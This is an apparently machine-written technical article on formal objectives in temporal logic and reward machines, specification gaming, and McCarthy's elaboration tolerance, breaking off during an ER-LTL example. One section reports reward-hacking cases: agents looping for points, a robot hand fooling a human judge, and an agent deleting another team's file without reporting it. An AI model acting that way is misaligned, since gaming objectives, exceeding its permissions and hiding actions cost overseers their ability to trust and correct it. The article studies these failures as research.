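# Elaboration tolerance and the patching of formal objectives after specification gaming

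## Formal objectives, specification gaming and patches

A formal objective is a task for an artificial agent, written in a language with exact semantics, so whether a run of the agent meets the objective can be calculated. Suppose an office robot has the objective "eventually deliver coffee". The shortest route from the coffee machine to the office passes a table with a vase on it. The robot takes that route, knocks the vase over and arrives with the coffee. The run fully meets the objective as written. The designer, who wanted to keep the vase, adds the clause "never break the vase".

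Episodes like this are familiar in machine learning, and the correction often looks as short as this one. Its actual length depends on the objective's parts.

### Propositions, traces and temporal logic

A formal objective refers to the office only through propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step. For example, *coffee* can stand for "the robot is at the coffee machine" and *office* for "the robot is at the office". A labelling function determines which propositions are true. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a map L: S × A × S → 2^P, where S is the set of environment states, A the set of actions and P the set of propositions. It takes the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and returns the set of propositions that are now true. In a physical robot, sensors and classifiers perform this labelling.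 Each run therefore produces a trace, a sequence σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … of sets of true propositions, and nothing else about the run affects whether it meets the objective.

If the designer began with only the propositions *coffee* and *office*, a run that breaks the vase and a run that goes round it produce traces that differ at most in how many empty steps they contain. No formula over those two propositions can specifically forbid breaking the vase. To add "Never break the vase", the designer must first add a proposition *broken*, with a sensor or rule to set its value, and then add the clause that uses it. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) state the general requirement that the labelling function must preserve enough of the history for the trace to determine the reward and when the task ends. They also point out that real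 labelling functions are noisy. If the vase detector misses the breakage, a correct clause about the vase still counts as satisfied.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for traces. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. LTL keeps "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds operators for time. The table gives the condition under which each operator holds at step i of a trace, where p and q are any formulas. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

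| Operator | Holds at step i when | Office example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always p | p holds at step i and at every later step | always not *broken*: the vase stays whole |
| eventually p | p holds at step i or at some later step | eventually *office*: the robot gets to the office at some point |
| next p | p holds at step i + 1 | always (if *coffee*, then next not *coffee*): the robot never occupies the coffee machine for two steps running |
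| p until q | q holds at some step k ≥ i, and p holds at every step from i to k − 1 | (not *office*) until *coffee*: the robot stays away from the office until it has been to the machine |

The "until" operator is stricter than the everyday word. It requires *coffee* to become true at some step, so a robot that never goes to the coffee machine violates the example even if it also never goes near the office.

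The delivery task requires nested operators, as in "eventually (*coffee* and eventually *office*)". This means that at some step the robot is at the machine, and at that step or a later one it is at the office. The designer's patch adds a second clause, "and always not *broken*". A robot that stands still for ever satisfies the new clause but not the old one, so the patched objective still requires a delivery.

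The delivery clause does not require the robot to deliver promptly. Logicians usually define LTL over infinite traces, although a variant covers tasks that end. Over an infinite trace, a single crash is enough to violate "always not *broken*", but no finite period of idleness violates the delivery clause, because the robot could still deliver later. A cup that arrives three weeks late therefore satisfies the clause, and a designer who wants prompt delivery must patch the formula again.

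### Reward machines

A trace either satisfies an LTL formula or does not. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, needs a numerical reward instead. In the coffee task, the robot should receive a reward for reaching the office only if it has already fetched coffee, so its position alone does not determine the reward. Researchers call such a reward non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history and not just on the current state and action.

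A reward machine supplies the missing memory. In its simple form it is a tuple ⟨Q, q₀, δ, ρ⟩ with four parts:

- Q is a finite set of states, which are stages of the task and not places in the office.
- q₀ is the initial state.
- δ: Q × 2^P → Q is the transition function. It takes the current stage and the propositions that are now true, and gives the next stage.
- ρ: Q × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function, which gives the payment for that transition.

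Toro Icarte and colleagues add a set of terminal states, where the task ends. In their general form, ρ returns a reward function over environment states and actions, and returning a single number is a special case. Because the set of machine states Q is finite, a machine can store only a bounded amount of information about the past.

The coffee task needs three states: q₀ for "no coffee yet", q₁ for "coffee fetched" and q₂ for "delivered". Parac and colleagues trace a run through OfficeWorld, a standard test environment on a 12-by-9 grid. The robot starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine and two cells above the office.

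| Move | Cell | True propositions | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | (4, 6) | none | q₀ | 0 |
| left | (3, 6) | *coffee* | q₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | q₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | q₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | *office* | q₂ | 1 |

The robot stands on cell (4, 6) twice, and the machine is in a different state each time. If the robot had gone straight down to the office, the machine would have stayed in q₀ and given no reward for reaching the same final cell.

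At each step, the labelling function turns the agent's latest move into a set of true propositions, and the machine follows the matching transition and outputs the reward attached to it. The agent chooses its next action based on both the environment state and the machine state. Given both, the reward no longer depends on anything earlier, so standard learning algorithms apply.

The two formalisms overlap a good deal. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, a designer can write a task in another language and have software translate it into a reward machine. Working with the machine directly has the advantage of letting the designer reward behaviour by degrees.

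Their running example already contains the vase rule. The office has decorations that break when the robot steps on them. Stepping on one, at either stage of the task, sends the machine to a terminal state with no reward, and the final transition gives a reward of 1 only if *office* is true and the decoration proposition is false. That proposition is true exactly when the robot stands on a decorated cell, so it records the robot's position but not the decoration's condition. This is enough in the gridworld, where stepping on a decoration is the only way to break it. In a real office, a robot might push a chair into the little table and knock over the vase. A labelling function of this kind would not register the fall, so the breakage would go unpenalized despite the patch.

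### Specification gaming, exploits and patches

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the objective as written but is not what the designer intended. An exploit is a behaviour, or family of behaviours, that games an objective. A patch is a change that a designer makes to an objective to exclude an exploit after observing it. The route through the vase is an exploit, and "always not *broken*" is the patch. The exploit is mild because the robot gained nothing from the breakage itself and only lacked a reason, under the objective, to go round.

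Machine-learning researchers also call specification gaming "reward hacking". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by learning systems, most of them newly told by the researchers involved. Gaming makes up a large part of the collection, and the paper divides it into two kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent follows the environment's rules but collects reward for something other than the real goal. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent reaches the goal through a bug or an omission.

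Their clearest example of a flawed reward is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to win races and used the in-game score as its reward, as was conventional at the time. But the score also goes up when a boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Unlike breaking the vase, this exploit earned more reward than the intended behaviour, so more training would only have entrenched it.

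Their example of an insufficiently constrained environment is a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of simulated agents. The reward was the obvious one, given to hiders for staying hidden and to seekers for finding them. But the first versions of the playground had no edges, so the hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going too far outside it. The agents then developed strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as barricading doorways, but later found more exploits. Seekers "surfed" on top of boxes to get over the hiders' forts, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders found that they could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to make it pass through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach.

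Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between their two categories fuzzy, and one of their cases suggests why. Agents in a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, so that the game's fairly competent built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers changed the boundary logic to stop the built-in AI from stepping in, so the survey lists the case under the environment. If they had penalised the handover instead, the case would have gone under the reward. The category therefore depends on the repair at least as much as on the behaviour, and only repairs that change the objective are patches. The penalty for leaving the hide-and-seek playground was a patch in this sense, while the fence around it changed the environment.

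The fault in a formal objective can also lie in the labelling function, which determines when a term such as *grasped* is true. In another case from the survey, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while a person watching through one camera judged whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Dharna and colleagues count this as exploitation of the reward, which is fair, since the person's judgement was the reward. If the task were written as a formal objective, though, the formula "eventually *grasped*" would be correct, and the fault would lie in how *grasped* was labelled. The team added visual cues to help the person judge depth. A repair like this changes which runs satisfy the formula without changing the formula itself.

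A collection like this cannot give a rate, because researchers remember and retell the surprising cases. For current systems, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which averages over 25 scenarios, reports cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the same comparison. The scenarios are ordinary jobs for AI agents, not temporal-logic tasks, so the figures do not measure how often the same models would game a formula. Some of the behaviour still resembles the vase example. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

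### The size of a patch and the number of patches

How small and local a fix can be depends on the formalism as well as on the exploit. The vase rule adds one clause to the LTL formula, but in the reward machine it affects the transitions out of both working states. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the term "elaboration tolerance" for how easily a formalism takes in new information of this kind.

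The size of each patch does not determine whether more will be needed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the video game Pokémon Red that was rewarded for seeing new screens. It stayed in the starting town, where the animated water and flowers kept producing screens that counted as new. Its designer raised the threshold for novelty, a change to one number, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The first repair in hide-and-seek was also small, a fence and a penalty, but further exploits followed. Conversely, a designer might have to redraw a reward machine from scratch after each exploit but need no more repairs after the third.

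Ease of patching is therefore poor evidence that patching will end. It may even mislead, because a designer who can exclude each exploit with one line has little reason to ask how many more lines will be needed. Dharna and colleagues recommend distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing, and a convenient notation does not remove the reason for distrust. To remove it, a designer would have to know how many exploits the environment and the labelling function allow, and whether each patch removes more exploits than it creates.

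## McCarthy's criterion of elaboration tolerance

A designer who adds "never break the vase" to an objective is elaborating it in McCarthy's sense, which means modifying a set of formal statements to take new information into account. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, counts a formalism as elaboration tolerant "to the extent that it is convenient to modify a set of facts" written in it when new phenomena turn up or circumstances change. He used English as his standard of comparison. Someone who knows a puzzle about a boat and then hears "there is an oar on each bank" can work out the new puzzle from that one sentence, and other people will agree on what it is. McCarthy wanted a logical language as elaboration tolerant as English combined with a listener's background knowledge, but he wrote that the paper did not achieve this.

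McCarthy was using the phrase "elaboration tolerance" in private notes by 1983, and it first appeared in print in 1988. *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts* (McCarthy, 1988) contrasted the idea with the usual textbook advice on modelling, which is to decide which phenomena matter before choosing symbols for them. He thought this impossible for common-sense knowledge, because an unexpected event can make something relevant that everyone had reasonably ignored. One of his examples is a program that plans air travel from an official timetable. If newspapers report that a summit meeting will start in Moscow on 29 May, an experienced travel agent might send the traveller through another city, but the program has no way to represent the report. McCarthy presented the full paper in London in 1998 and was still revising it in September 2003.

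### A river crossing in three numbers

McCarthy's test case is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the missionaries on either bank are ever outnumbered, the cannibals there will eat them. How can all six get across?

The computer scientist Saul Amarel treated the puzzle as a small problem in transport scheduling. In his encoding, a state is a triple (m, c, b), which gives the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. Each crossing carries one missionary, two missionaries, one cannibal, two cannibals or one of each, and moves the boat to the other side. A state is safe if

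(m = 0 or m ≥ c) and (m = 3 or m ≤ c).

The first half of the condition covers the starting bank. The second covers the far bank, which holds 3 − m missionaries and 3 − c cannibals. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 triples, and a short search finds a solution with eleven crossings:

331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

The encoding is hard to improve on for solving this one puzzle. McCarthy objected in his early note *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972) that it "is not the problem but the solution". Whoever wrote the encoding had already worked out that only head counts matter and that the boat is the only way across, and those decisions become visible when the puzzle changes.

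Suppose there are four missionaries and four cannibals. The starting state becomes 441, and each 3 in the safety condition and in the limits on m and c becomes a 4. The designer has to find all of these 3s, but the triple itself survives. (The new puzzle has no solution.)

Adding oars requires larger changes to the encoding. There is one oar on each bank, and one person can cross with a single oar, but two people need both. The triple has no place for oars, so the state needs a fourth number, and every move must also specify how many oars travel. The solution is to send a cannibal over alone to fetch the second oar and then proceed as before. In the original encoding, this trip starts and ends at 331, so a search that discards repeated states would reject it.

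In another of McCarthy's variants, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water, so four missionaries and four cannibals can now cross. At the critical moment, three cannibals are already on the far bank. Two missionaries row over while Jesus walks beside them, and all three arrive together. The number m does not distinguish one missionary from another, so the encoding needs new moves and a new component that records which bank Jesus is on.

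The last variant allows three missionaries who are alone with a cannibal to convert him. A conversion leaves four missionaries and two cannibals, so the far bank no longer holds 3 − m missionaries. McCarthy points out that the subtraction relied on "a law of conservation of missionaries". The safety condition is now wrong, although it looked like a plain statement of the rules. The designer must record the two banks separately or count conversions, and must also add an action other than crossing.

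Only the change from three to four leaves the form of the state unchanged. McCarthy attributes most of the problem to the axioms' fixed list of possible states. If two situations have the same triple, no added sentence about triples can distinguish them. The office robot's first objective had the same defect, since no formula over *coffee* and *office* could refer to the vase.

A designer might try to avoid the trouble by starting with a richer encoding. If the encoding let every property change over time, for example, conversion would be easy to add. McCarthy found this tempting but suspected that it led to an infinite regress, and admitted that he could not yet formulate the problem. The 1988 notes give a more practical reason for doubt, which is that the designer would have to know in advance which properties will matter.

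### Adding sentences and performing surgery

McCarthy ranks changes by how much they disturb the existing formalization. The simplest is an additive elaboration, which only adds sentences. Changing the value of a parameter comes next. Adding an argument to a function or predicate is a larger change. For instance, to allow cannibals to be converted into missionaries, "x is a missionary" must become "x is a missionary in situation s", and every sentence that uses the predicate needs the extra argument.

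Changing three missionaries to four shows why parameters are awkward in logic. A person who hears "there are four of each" can adjust, but in ordinary logic a sentence giving the number as four contradicts the sentence giving it as three. McCarthy thought that people treat the original problem as an object and give an instruction about it, "change the numbers to four". A formalism might do the same by adding a sentence in a higher-level language that describes the facts.

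For the puzzle itself he used the situation calculus, a logic in which situations are objects and actions produce new ones. The notation does not fix the set of situations, so there is room to state further facts about them. One of his axioms gives the capacity of the boat:

Crossable(group, b₁, b₂, s) → 0 < Card(group) < 3

Card(group) is the number of people in the group. A group can cross from bank b₁ to bank b₂ in situation s only if it has one or two members. To let Jesus cross without taking up a seat, a designer could replace the axiom with one that leaves him out of the count:

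Crossable(group, b₁, b₂, s) → 0 < Card(group \ {Jesus}) < 3

McCarthy rejects even this tiny edit as "education by brain surgery", because the designer has to know the exact form of the axiom to change it, whereas a person can learn the same fact by being told. Adding a whole page of new sentences would not count as surgery, since it leaves the existing axioms unchanged.

McCarthy also offers an additive version, in which any group that can cross can also cross with Jesus. He calls this something of a cheat, since it leaves out walking on water. A worse problem, which he does not mention, is that if the capacity axiom stays in force, it and the new sentence together imply that no two ordinary people can use the boat. If they could, they could also cross with Jesus, which would make a group of three. A sentence meant to allow more crossings therefore allows fewer. In classical logic, an added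 sentence can rule out possibilities but never restore them, so a designer cannot lift a prohibition by adding a permission.

### Why additions require nonmonotonic reasoning

McCarthy concludes that elaboration tolerance requires a nonmonotonic logic, in which adding a sentence can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Under his axiom for crossing the river, the group ends up on the other bank unless something about the crossing is abnormal. The reasoner assumes no more abnormality than the sentences require. To introduce the oars, the designer adds a sentence that makes a crossing abnormal if the group has more people than the boat has oars. Before the addition, the reasoner concludes that any two people on the boat's side can cross. Afterwards, it withdraws that conclusion for a boat with one oar, although the crossing axiom is unchanged.

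McCarthy had argued for this kind of reasoning in 1980, in the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of his paper *Circumscription*. He imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests going half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle's text doesn't rule out a bridge. When McCarthy modifies the puzzle to exclude bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row. When told the official solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, and after McCarthy rules that out too, the solver brings up a sea monster.

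McCarthy calls this character "an inventive dunce", and the exchange is recognisably specification gaming followed by patching. He did not think the poser should keep adding patches, or add a blanket clause saying that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. People do not need such a clause, and the only version without loopholes might amount to Amarel's encoding in English. His alternative, circumscription, lets a reasoner conjecture that the only things of a certain kind are those whose existence follows from the stated facts and common knowledge. Since the puzzle mentions no bridge, the reasoner can conclude that there is none, and withdraw that conclusion if somebody later mentions one.

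Some people had suggested to McCarthy that a bridge is merely improbable. He replied that a solver settles on the normal reading before thinking of bridges or sea monsters, so there is no list of possibilities to which probabilities could apply. He was more cautious about using circumscription outside puzzles, since someone who met these six travellers by a real river would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. That caution matters for formal objectives because a default can settle what follows from the designer's text without removing a bridge from the environment, and a learning agent that finds the bridge can still use it.

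The dunce's complaints about the boat illustrate the qualification problem, which is the difficulty of listing every condition under which an action or rule works as expected. Varzinczak (2014), in *On Action Theory Change*, gives the example of an agent buying coffee from a machine. An agent with a token can usually buy coffee, but not if its arm has rusted and stuck. The ramification problem is the difficulty of listing every indirect effect of an action. Buying a coffee also gives the agent a hot drink, because coffee is hot. The designer would like this effect to follow without a separate sentence, as well as the effects in longer chains, such as when a pushed chair tips a table and breaks a vase.

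McCarthy uses elaboration to test proposed solutions to the qualification and ramification problems. A good solution to the qualification problem should tolerate added preconditions, such as the need for oars, and a good solution to the ramification problem should likewise tolerate added effects. He notes that several formalisms already allowed such additions, provided that the designer adds the sentences before the nonmonotonic reasoning takes place. Minimising abnormality had a known flaw, the Yale shooting problem, in which simple minimisation fails to give the intended prediction. The repair that McCarthy adopted works only for predicting the future from the present and allows no premises about the future, which he counted as a limit on elaboration tolerance.

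### The 19 elaborations in TAL-C

McCarthy's paper lists 19 elaborations of the puzzle as a challenge to other formalisms. Vladimir Lifschitz had implemented ten of them by 2000, using a program called the Causal Calculator. Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, modelled all 19 in TAL-C, a nonmonotonic logic with explicit time and concurrent actions. They borrowed the idea of classes from object-oriented programming. Each kind of thing in the puzzle is a class with its own rules, which subclasses inherit but can override.

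To make the test fair, they tried to write the basic model as if they did not know which elaborations would follow. They represented missionaries and cannibals as groups with a size, not as individuals, and wrote the boat's capacity of two directly into a rule. For a boat that carries three, they added a subclass of boat with an adjustable capacity, which overrides the old rule. They put Jesus in a new subclass of missionary groups whose members can move between unconnected places, and handled conversion with one added rule that shrinks the cannibal group and enlarges the missionary group. The elaboration in which everyone has a different hat was harder, because hats belong to individuals. They added individuals and tied each person's movements to the changing group sizes. The resulting model is more complicated than one built from individuals would have been, but the old rules stayed in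 place.

Gustafsson and Kvarnström did not remove or edit any part of the original domain description in any of the 19 cases. They avoided this by writing each overridable rule, from the start, to apply unless a subclass overrides it. Someone who adds a subclass needs to know the rule's name but not its contents, so they need to know much less than they would for what McCarthy calls brain surgery.

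The result is still more limited than 19 successes out of 19 suggests. Gustafsson and Kvarnström separated the general domain from the particular problem and rewrote the problem each time. Changing the number of missionaries and cannibals from three each to four each meant replacing two numbers, the "minor" surgery that McCarthy had hoped to avoid. They also needed a controller to search for plans, and some elaborations conflicted with its rules. One rule prevented pointless repetition by requiring at least one group to change size at every step, and they had to override it to let someone fetch the oar. Another rule kept the boat from standing empty, and they had to disable it when they added a bridge.

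TAL-C also doesn't support reasoning about probability, which is needed for the elaboration in which a cannibal alone in the boat will steal it with probability 1/10. Gustafsson and Kvarnström worked around this by giving the boat a number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 whenever a cannibal is alone in it. In the eleven-crossing solution above, a cannibal rows alone four times, so the chance of success would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. This assumes that the occasions are independent. McCarthy had wanted a language that could also express the possibility that a particular cannibal is a thief who always steals boats when alone.

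Two of the 19 elaborations make the puzzle unsolvable: one has four missionaries and four cannibals, and in the other the missionaries cannot row. Gustafsson and Kvarnström did not prove this within the logic. Their controller takes the length of the plan as an input, so ruling out plans of every length requires further reasoning outside the controller. When the missionaries cannot row, the puzzle is unsolvable because every solution to the original puts two of them in the boat together at some point. McCarthy had set a stricter requirement, that a formalism allow this lemma to be both stated and proved.

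A small elaboration can also make a puzzle take much longer to solve. For the version with an island in the river, Gustafsson and Kvarnström only had to declare one new object and change the head counts, but their program took 165.5 seconds to find a plan, compared with 1.5 seconds for the original puzzle. They caution that such timings can change drastically with minor details such as the order in which objects are declared.

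### Modular theories

Classes helped because one could be changed without changing the others. Logicians have made this idea precise for action theories, which contain static laws about how the world can be and laws about what actions do and when they are possible. In *Action Theory Evolution* (2008), a theory is modular if every action-free statement that follows from the whole theory also follows from its static laws alone.

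The example of a non-modular theory there is again a coffee machine. One law makes buying possible in every state, and another makes it impossible without a token. Together they imply that the agent always has a token, although no static law contains that claim. A third law makes the agent lose its token when it buys, so the theory contradicts itself. Each law looks reasonable alone, so the fault is easy to miss. The designer can remove the conflict by making buying possible only when the agent has a token.

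Herzig and Varzinczak (2018), in *Metatheory of actions*, argue that modular theories are easier to understand and more elaboration tolerant in McCarthy's sense. That seems right for this kind of hidden interaction. Varzinczak also relies on modularity in his algorithms for withdrawing a law while changing as little else as possible. For example, if the machine runs out of cups and the agent learns that buying does not always yield a hot drink, the revised theory should no longer guarantee the drink but should still say that buying uses up the token. Varzinczak proves his algorithms correct for modular theories and shows that a designer needs to compute modularity at most once as a theory evolves.

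This work starts with a particular law to add or remove and computes the result. McCarthy instead started with a desired effect and looked for the sentences that would produce it. A designer who has just watched an agent exploit an objective faces the same problem as McCarthy, because the designer knows which behaviour to prevent but does not yet know which sentence would prevent it.

Modularity can also conflict with elaboration tolerance. In *Extending Classical Logic with Inductive Definitions*, Denecker uses "modularity" to mean that modules keep their meaning when combined, so every model of the combined theory must be a model of each module. Adding a module can then never invalidate an earlier conclusion, but elaboration tolerance sometimes requires new information to do so.

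Denecker's logic accommodates both by treating definitions differently from other sentences. A definition lists the cases in which a predicate is true, and the predicate is false in all others. Adding a case is nonmonotonic, because something that was false by default can become true. Adding a whole new definition or an ordinary axiom is monotonic. The designer therefore has to think about where a sentence goes. For example, Denecker defines a father as a male parent, a mother as a female parent, and a parent as a father or a mother. These are compatible as three separate definitions. If a designer merges them into one, all three relations become empty, because nobody can qualify as a parent without first being a father or mother, or as a father or mother without first being a parent.

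A patch that forbids something, such as "never break the vase", can be added as an axiom without weakening any earlier guarantee. A patch that permits an exception, such as "unless the owner asks for it", has to weaken a guarantee, so it is additive only if the original rule allowed for exceptions, as rules in nonmonotonic temporal logics do.

### A matter of degree

McCarthy defined elaboration tolerance by how convenient a formalism is to modify, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. Amir (2001), in *Toward a Formalization of Elaboration Tolerance*, approached it through adding and deleting axioms. Another attempt, *Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance*, put two representations of the puzzle into a theorem prover and used abstraction to help find solutions.

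An example that McCarthy credits to Tom Costello shows one reason elaboration tolerance is hard to measure. Suppose the puzzle gives the boat's capacity as "one less than the number of missionaries" instead of "two". With three missionaries, the two versions have the same logical consequences. With four missionaries and four cannibals, Costello's boat holds three and everyone can cross, but the original boat still holds two and they cannot. A measure that compared only the consequences of the two original theories would rate them as equal.

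Any comparison of elaboration tolerance also depends on which changes someone has in mind. Amarel's encoding is fairly easy to adapt if only the numbers of people will vary, but hard to adapt if oars might be added. McCarthy could choose and publish his own list of elaborations, whereas the designer of an objective learns which patches are necessary partly from the exploits the agent happens to find.

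McCarthy's list also remained open. In April 2003 he added a twentieth elaboration, in which a person who has rowed twice is too tired to row again. He also had to correct an old entry. He had written that if the boat holds three, four of each can cross but not five, and Joohyung Lee showed that five can. McCarthy had misjudged what a one-sentence change to a toy puzzle would allow. Such a list would remain open even with an ideal formalism, because the inventive dunce could keep making new proposals even if the poser could answer each one by adding a sentence.

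## Adding constraints and exceptions to a temporal-logic objective

The patch "and always not *broken*" is a constraint, meaning that it adds a demand to the office robot's delivery task. If the owner later patches the objective so that the robot is free to break the vase on request, that patch is an exception, meaning that it relaxes an existing demand. Each takes one short sentence in English, but LTL handles them very differently.

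### Why "and" never admits a new trace

A formula f entails a formula h if every trace that satisfies f also satisfies h. LTL is monotonic, which means that if f entails h, then "f and g" entails h too, whatever g is. The proof takes two lines:

1. By the definition of "and", a trace that satisfies "f and g" satisfies f.
2. Every trace that satisfies f satisfies h, so this trace satisfies h.

Now let h be f itself. Every trace that satisfies "f and g" also satisfies f. A new conjunct can therefore remove traces from the set that meets the objective, but it can never add any.

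This matters when an agent finds another loophole after a patch. Suppose that the robot, now forbidden to break the vase, pushes the whole table aside and blocks a fire exit. The same run would have satisfied the original delivery task, so the patch did not create the loophole. The robot chose this run only after the patch ruled out the shorter route past the vase. A designer who had looked for unwanted ways to satisfy the original formula could have found the blocked exit before the robot did.

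The lemma assumes that the patch does not change the environment or the labels of the old propositions. Adding *broken* to the vocabulary is harmless here, because the delivery clause does not mention it and accepts the same runs as before. Retraining the classifier behind *office* is riskier, because if the new classifier counts the corridor as part of the office, runs that used to fail will succeed even though the formula is unchanged.

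When a designer adds a constraint with "and", the "and" has to join the new clause to the whole formula. For example, if the designer instead changes the condition in "always (if *alarm* then *stop*)" to "*alarm* and *smoke*", the rule applies less often, and a robot that ignores an alarm when there is no smoke now satisfies it.

An exception has to admit traces that the old formula excluded, so by the lemma no added conjunct can express one. The designer has to edit the old formula instead. For the vase, a correct edit is "(always not *broken*) or ((not *broken*) until *asked*)". The more obvious "always (*asked* or not *broken*)" is wrong because the vase stays broken after the owner has stopped asking, so the robot would violate the formula one step later. The correct edit is still short, but the designer has to find the right clause, know its exact form and think about time. McCarthy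 objected to this kind of surgery even when the change was small.

### N-LTL and exceptions declared in advance

*Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification* (Baral and Zhao, 2007) proposed N-LTL, an extension of LTL that lets a designer relax a goal by adding to it. The designer marks part of a formula with a label, and later rules list exceptions under that label. Software then translates the formula and rules together into an ordinary LTL formula. *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents* (Zhao, 2010) gives a fuller account.

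The mark also determines whether exceptions are weak or strong. If the designer marks a sub-formula f as open to weak exceptions, the translation replaces f with "f or e", where e is any of the listed exceptions. If the designer marks f as open to strong exceptions, the translation replaces f with e. If nobody lists an exception, f stays unchanged.

In Zhao's example, a professor asks a robot to copy a document and fetch coffee, then learns that the coffee has sold out. The original goal is "eventually (*coffee* and *copy* and eventually *office*)", with *coffee* open to weak exceptions. If the professor adds the exception *tea*, the robot can bring either coffee or tea. If the professor adds "true", which holds at every step, the robot no longer has to bring a drink. A longer exception lets the robot bring back the copy first and look for coffee later. If *coffee* were open to strong exceptions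 instead, adding *tea* would mean that only tea could satisfy that part of the goal.

The professor has to choose between the two marks before knowing what will go wrong. *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences* (Son, Pontelli and Baral) calls this a weakness of the language. The professor also has to guess which parts of the goal will need exceptions. *Copy* has no mark in the example, so no added rule can relax it.

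A robot looking for shortcuts may also exploit the weak exception by bringing tea when there is plenty of coffee, because "*coffee* or *tea*" does not require the coffee to have sold out. To prevent this, the professor would have to write the shortage into the exception.

### ER-LTL and its translation

*Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals* (Baral and Zhao, 2008) replaced N-LTL with a more flexible language, ER-LTL ("ER" stands for "exceptions and revisions"). Every rule has the form "normally, if f₁ then f₂, with exceptions given by the rules under label r". Each rule is attached either to g, the overall goal, or to the label of another rule, to which it is an exception. The designer no longer has to declare the kind of exception in advance, because each exception has its own consequent.

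Their first illustration comes from the literature on nonmonotonic reasoning and has no temporal operators:

| Rule | Attached to | If | Then normally | Label for its exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | g | *bird* | *fly* | r₁ |
| 2 | r₁ | *penguin* | not *fly* | r₂ |
| 3 | r₁ | *wounded* | true (no requirement) | r₃ |
| 4 | r₂ | *flying penguin* | *fly* | r₄ |

The translation works from the innermost exceptions outwards. Suppose a rule "if c₀ then d₀" has the exceptions "if c₁ then d₁" up to "if cₖ then dₖ", and these have no exceptions left to process. The translation narrows the original rule to "if c₀ and none of c₁, …, cₖ, then d₀", and for each exception it adds a rule "if c₀ and cᵢ, then dᵢ". It attaches all these rules to whatever the original was attached to. The procedure repeats until it reaches g, and then joins the resulting rules with "and". No label may depend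 on itself, because the procedure would then never finish.

In the bird program, rule 2 comes first because its only exception, rule 4, has none of its own. Rule 2 splits in two: a penguin that is not a flying penguin does not fly, and a penguin that is a flying penguin does. Both halves are exceptions under r₁, together with the rule about wounded birds. The next pass folds all three into rule 1. After simplification, the LTL formula is the conjunction of these clauses:

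- if *bird* and not *penguin* and not *wounded*, then *fly*;
- if *bird* and *penguin* and not *flying penguin*, then not *fly*;
- if *bird* and *penguin* and *flying penguin*, then *fly*.

The rule about wounded birds has no clause of its own, because "then true" adds no requirement. The rule appears only as a condition in the first clause. A wounded flying penguin therefore has to fly, although rule 3 seemed to excuse every wounded bird. To excuse them all, the designer would have to repeat the exemption under r₂ and r₄.

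ER-LTL is nonmonotonic even though its programs are translated into plain LTL. When the designer adds a rule, the software translates the enlarged program again, so the designer doesn't have to edit the formula by hand. The new formula need not entail the old one.

### An errand revised three times

Baral and Zhao's main example is about John, who sends an agent for coffee and keeps remembering things. First he recalls that the coffee machine was broken, and says that tea will do if it still is. Then a colleague tells him that a new machine may have arrived. Finally he remembers that he takes sugar in tea and wants the tea machine on its hottest setting. John never edits a rule:

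| Occasion | Attached to | If | Then normally | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First request | g | true | eventually (*coffee* and eventually *back*) | r₀ |
| The machine may be broken | r₀ | true | eventually ((*coffee*, with exceptions under r₂) and eventually *back*) | r₁ |
| The same | r₂ | *broken* | *tea* | r₃ |
| A new machine may be there | r₃ | *new machine* | *coffee* | r₄ |
| Sugar and temperature | r₃ | not *new machine* | *hot* and next (*tea* and *sugar*) | r₅ |

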